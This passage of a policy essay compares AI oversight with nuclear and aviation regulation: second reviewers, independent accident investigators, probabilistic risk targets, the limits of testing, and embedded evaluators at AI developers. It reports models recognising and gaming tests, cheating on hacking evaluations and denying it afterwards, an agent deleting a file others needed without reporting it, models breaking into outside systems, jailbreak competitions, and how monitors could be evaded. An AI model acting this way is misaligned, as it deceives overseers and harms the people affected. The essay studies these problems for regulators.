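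A second regulator can find even more. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn, and found that federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that hopes of later jobs explained the state examiners' leniency, so a second reviewer can be useful even when the first has not been captured.

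But the reviewers must work independently. EASA had approved the 737 MAX largely on the strength of the FAA's work, and it missed the danger too. After the second crash, it grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did and then did its own review. Similarly, if an EU AI agency accepted American test results for a model, its approval would not provide an independent check.

The strongest evidence concerns who chooses and pays the tester. In Gujarat, India, factories normally hired the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them at random. A central fund paid these auditors, other experts repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories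 polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The results are still strong evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, including those that some developers have placed inside their companies.

Courts are a weaker check on leniency. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts had reviewed only 8% of 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. In the EU, a company can challenge a decision against it, but a citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient usually cannot get the case heard. Lawsuits therefore tend to push a European regulator towards leniency.

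### Separate accident investigators

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to admit that it should not have approved the product. The United States avoids this problem in transport by leaving accident investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. The NTSB cannot fine companies or change rules. It publishes the causes it finds and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has adopted most of those it has received.

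After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft, the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision in the factory, and also criticised Boeing's regulator, the FAA, for failing to deal with repeated problems there. The FAA would have found it harder to criticise itself. We cannot say how many accidents separate investigators have prevented, because nobody has run an experiment on them and aviation became safer for many other reasons. But they cost little compared with the regulators they examine, and they can find failures that those regulators have a reason to overlook.

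EU law requires member states to keep air accident investigators independent of the authorities that certify aircraft, but it has no equivalent rule for AI. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Office was responsible for investigating the company and, in effect, for judging the Office's own supervision. A small investigation body with the right to obtain records from developers and the Office could examine such incidents, even if the EU never creates an independent enforcement agency.

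## What nuclear and aviation regulators can measure and AI regulators cannot yet

Nuclear and aviation regulators estimate how likely an accident is before it happens, and they can compare the estimate with a numerical target. No AI regulator can do this yet, because nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a disaster involving a frontier model, and AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence.

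### One in 10,000 and one in a billion

In 1986 the NRC set a goal that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. That is hard to check directly, so NRC staff use a simpler benchmark of less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious damage to a reactor's core per year of operation. A plant that misses the benchmark does not automatically lose its license, but the NRC considers the risk of core damage when the owner wants to change the plant.

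The FAA and EASA require any system failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The figure is based on past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from system failures, or about one per 10 million hours. Officials assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that would destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or 1 in a billion.

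The figure of 100 was a rough assumption, so the target is partly a convention. It is still useful because manufacturers know how much safety is enough and the regulator has a clear ground for refusing approval.

### How engineers build the figure from parts

Nobody can watch a reactor for 10,000 years, so engineers calculate the accident rate from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

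Suppose a core will melt if the plant loses outside electricity, both backup generators fail to start and a steam-driven pump fails. In this invented example, outside power fails once in 20 years, each generator fails to start once in 50 attempts, and the pump fails once in 10 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of all four in a given year is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000. Engineers make the same calculation for broken pipes, fires, floods and earthquakes, add up the results and compare the total with 1 in 10,000.

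Aircraft designers also multiply failure probabilities. If an airliner can fly on any one of three hydraulic systems, and each fails independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The manufacturer can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 on a test rig within months.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a shared problem, such as contaminated fuel, stops both generators one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 700, and this kind of core melt becomes three and a half times as likely. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded almost all of the backup generators. On a DC-10 over Iowa in 1989, fragments of a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems, and 112 people died.

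Engineers must also correctly judge how bad each failure would be. Boeing rated a false activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic", so the one-in-a-billion target did not apply.

The worldwide accident record is a rough check on calculated meltdown risks. Five large power reactors have had core meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Designs and countries differ, so this rate does not refute the estimate for any particular American plant, but it is a good reason to treat such estimates as approximate.

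### What testing alone can show

Without a fault tree, a regulator would have to run the whole system many times and count the failures. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the regulator needs enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p trials when p is small.

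| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | Over 300 years with 95 reactors |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | About 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night |

A single failure along the way would raise the 30,000 to about 47,000.

Aviation regulators already oversee one technology, software, that they cannot assess with fault trees. Engineers can measure how quickly parts wear out, but software does not wear out, and a line of code has no failure rate. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not establish that flight software had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. The FAA and EASA therefore require the manufacturer to write down what the software has to do, trace the code to those requirements and test it, rather than provide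 a failure probability. The checks are strictest where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

This method does not carry over to a frontier model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can identify which of them fulfil a particular requirement. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers narrower systems and calls for the manufacturer to define their operating conditions in advance.

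AI does have one advantage, which is that a developer can test a model on 30,000 questions in a day. But people also use models far more often than they start reactors. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and has passed 3 million tests without giving a dangerous answer. The upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is 1 in a million, which would still allow 100 a day.

### Why AI tests fit the formula badly

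The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. An aircraft engine operates within a known range of speeds, temperatures and altitudes, and engineers can test the extremes. People use the same AI model to write wedding speeches, repair databases and plan chemistry experiments, and they keep finding new uses, so testers cannot draw a representative sample of everything the model will be used for.

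Some users also look for failures on purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a competition in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people succeeded at least once. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill clearly varies. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the best attacker could do, and that attacker can also publish the method.

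A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models do this, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the regulator can learn from 3 million clean results only how it behaves in tests.

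Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a similar problem until 2015, because their software recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator would likewise need evidence from real use, and the developer and its customers hold most of it.

Models can also pass a test without having the ability that it measures. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all broken the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese summary of the results by 茄子 (2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of its 475 runs). AISI treats its rates as minimums because the software that looks for cheating may miss some cases. The Next Web's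 *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time when researchers asked about it afterwards.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Strict warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. Two earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of test logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all count cheating the same way, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, an engineer could not build a fault tree using a part whose measured failure rate varied this much between audits.

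### Cheating rates and risk reports in late 2026

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

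The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, so the results could help a hospital choose between models. They are weaker evidence of how any one model would behave in a new situation. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each version of them five times, which shows how consistently a model handles those scenarios but not how it would handle a new one. By the 3/n formula, a model that never cheated in any of the 25 could still cheat in up to 12% of similar situations.

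It is also unclear how far minor cheating predicts serious harm. The report behind Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the two are linked. InternetUA mentions some supporting evidence, an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody can convert a cheating rate of 4% into a probability of disaster, the way an engineer can convert a pump's failure rate. The conversion would also change over time. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often.

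Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the closest things AI has to a reactor's risk assessment. Like a fault tree, it divides the path to a catastrophe into steps. A model would have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company's tests would have to miss this, and its safeguards would have to fail. The report describes the likelihood of these steps in words instead of numbers. It rates severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

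One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 1 in 50 for the first reader and 1 in 2,500 for the second. The steps also may not be independent, because a model that could hide its aims from tests would probably also be good at hiding them from the company's monitors. Both protections could then fail together, as the generators at Fukushima did.

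METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, not that the safeguards were convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument based on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

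METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on the previous report's section about AI that automates research, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". By August, models were scoring too high on Anthropic's best tests of this ability for the tests to tell them apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Engineers who disagree about a reactor can at least check which failure rate or assumption they disagree about.

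### Who holds the evidence

Developers' records are the best source on how models behave outside tests, but even the developers find them hard to search. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access by mistake, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

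Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search included millions of runs in which such an incident was hardly possible. A regulator who received only one of these figures could easily misread it. An official who had asked in July for every hacking test with internet access would have received an incomplete answer, even from a fully cooperative company.

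The AI Office has few people who could spot such problems. About 40 of its 140 staff work in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The two figures may describe the same unit at different times, and either would be small for the work. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. The NRC had nearly 3,000 employees in 2024 for about 95 power reactors, though it also regulates nuclear waste and radioactive materials.

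Pay makes it hard to hire more experts. The Commission pays its staff on a fixed scale, while leading AI companies offer researchers salaries and shares that can be worth several times as much. An independent agency would not automatically pay better, because EU agencies normally follow the same staff rules, but legislators can make exceptions. Congress lets American banking regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, and the European Central Bank sets its own salaries.

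The Office also buys expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can supply skills that the Commission cannot hire, but the Office still needs people who can judge the quality of a test. The pool of specialists is small, and many work with the developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the company's evaluators. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to continue its research has a reason not to offend that developer, even when a regulator is paying for the test.

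### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

The NRC narrows its knowledge gap by keeping inspectors at every nuclear plant. Under its rules, the plant's owner must give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can read the plant's records, attend meetings and watch repairs. The NRC pays the inspectors, publishes their reports and decides whether to grant an owner's request to keep commercial secrets confidential.

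Inspectors on site can still miss problems. At Davis-Besse, they did not discover that leaking acid was eating through the reactor's lid, despite signs of the leak. But on-site inspectors can see how a company works between formal reviews, which no application or test report shows.

Two AI developers began something similar in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company equipment and "employee-like access". The company says it wants its evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

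Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models shortly before release. Testing at that stage would have been too late to prevent the hack of Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

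The evaluators have much less freedom than the NRC's inspectors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic soon used this right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could have helped other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the evidence was missing.

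This is better than the arrangement for the October review of misalignment risk, which METR based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it removed nothing. But readers of the newer assessment still have to trust METR's judgment, because they cannot see most of the evidence behind it.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on each request for further access. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees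 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

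| | NRC inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | Federal rules | Agreement with Anthropic | Agreement with OpenAI |
| **Length** | As long as the plant runs | Ongoing | Six weeks |
| **Control over publication** | The NRC decides what stays confidential | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
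| **After a serious finding** | The NRC can order a shutdown | METR can publish its conclusions | Transluce can publish, and can inform OpenAI's safety committee |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The last point matters most, because a developer could end a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome report, whereas a reactor owner who locked out an NRC inspector would break the law. The AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand documents and test models, but it has nobody inside the companies who would know what to ask for.

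### How nuclear and aviation regulators began

Defenders of early AI regulation can reply that nuclear and aviation regulators also started without mature science. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, decades before anyone set a one-in-a-billion target. Its first full-scale nuclear power plant opened in 1957, but the first major study of reactor accident probabilities, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, appeared only in 1975, and the NRC's safety goals followed in 1986.

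In the meantime, regulators limited the damage an accident could do. They required heavy containment buildings, which they could justify without an accurate accident probability. They also preferred sites away from large cities and made designers assume that a major pipe would break, however unlikely that was. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material.

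Engineers then learned from failures what to measure. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Regulators could then write rules on metal fatigue. Rasmussen had warned in his study that small leaks and operators' mistakes could be more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Critics showed that the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that operators misunderstood. Reactor owners then set up an institute to share operating experience, and the NRC made more use of probability studies. Years of records on pumps, valves and generators made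 the estimates more reliable.

AI developers could collect such records much faster. They can store nearly everything a model does and run the same test again, which nobody could do with a crashed Comet. But the records go out of date. Engineers can learn a good deal about a type of generator from its failures in the previous decade. OpenAI, by contrast, went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between AISI's report in July 2026 and Gray Swan's tests in November, and nobody knows how much the older model's failures reveal about the newer one. If an AI regulator needed 30 years to develop its methods, as the nuclear regulators did, the models it studied would be out of use before the methods were ready.

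A company's procedures may change more slowly than its models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report (2026), it concluded that, for misalignment risks, assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at release.

Some of those procedures are also easier to measure than a model's aims. Suppose evaluators secretly plant 300 forbidden actions in a company's systems and its monitors catch all of them. The monitors then probably miss at most about 1% of actions like the planted ones. A capable model might find a kind of action the evaluators had not thought of, so this figure would be much weaker evidence of safety than a reactor's core damage estimate. But a regulator could set a minimum score on the test now, repeat it after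 every major release, and restrict how the company used its models if the monitors failed.
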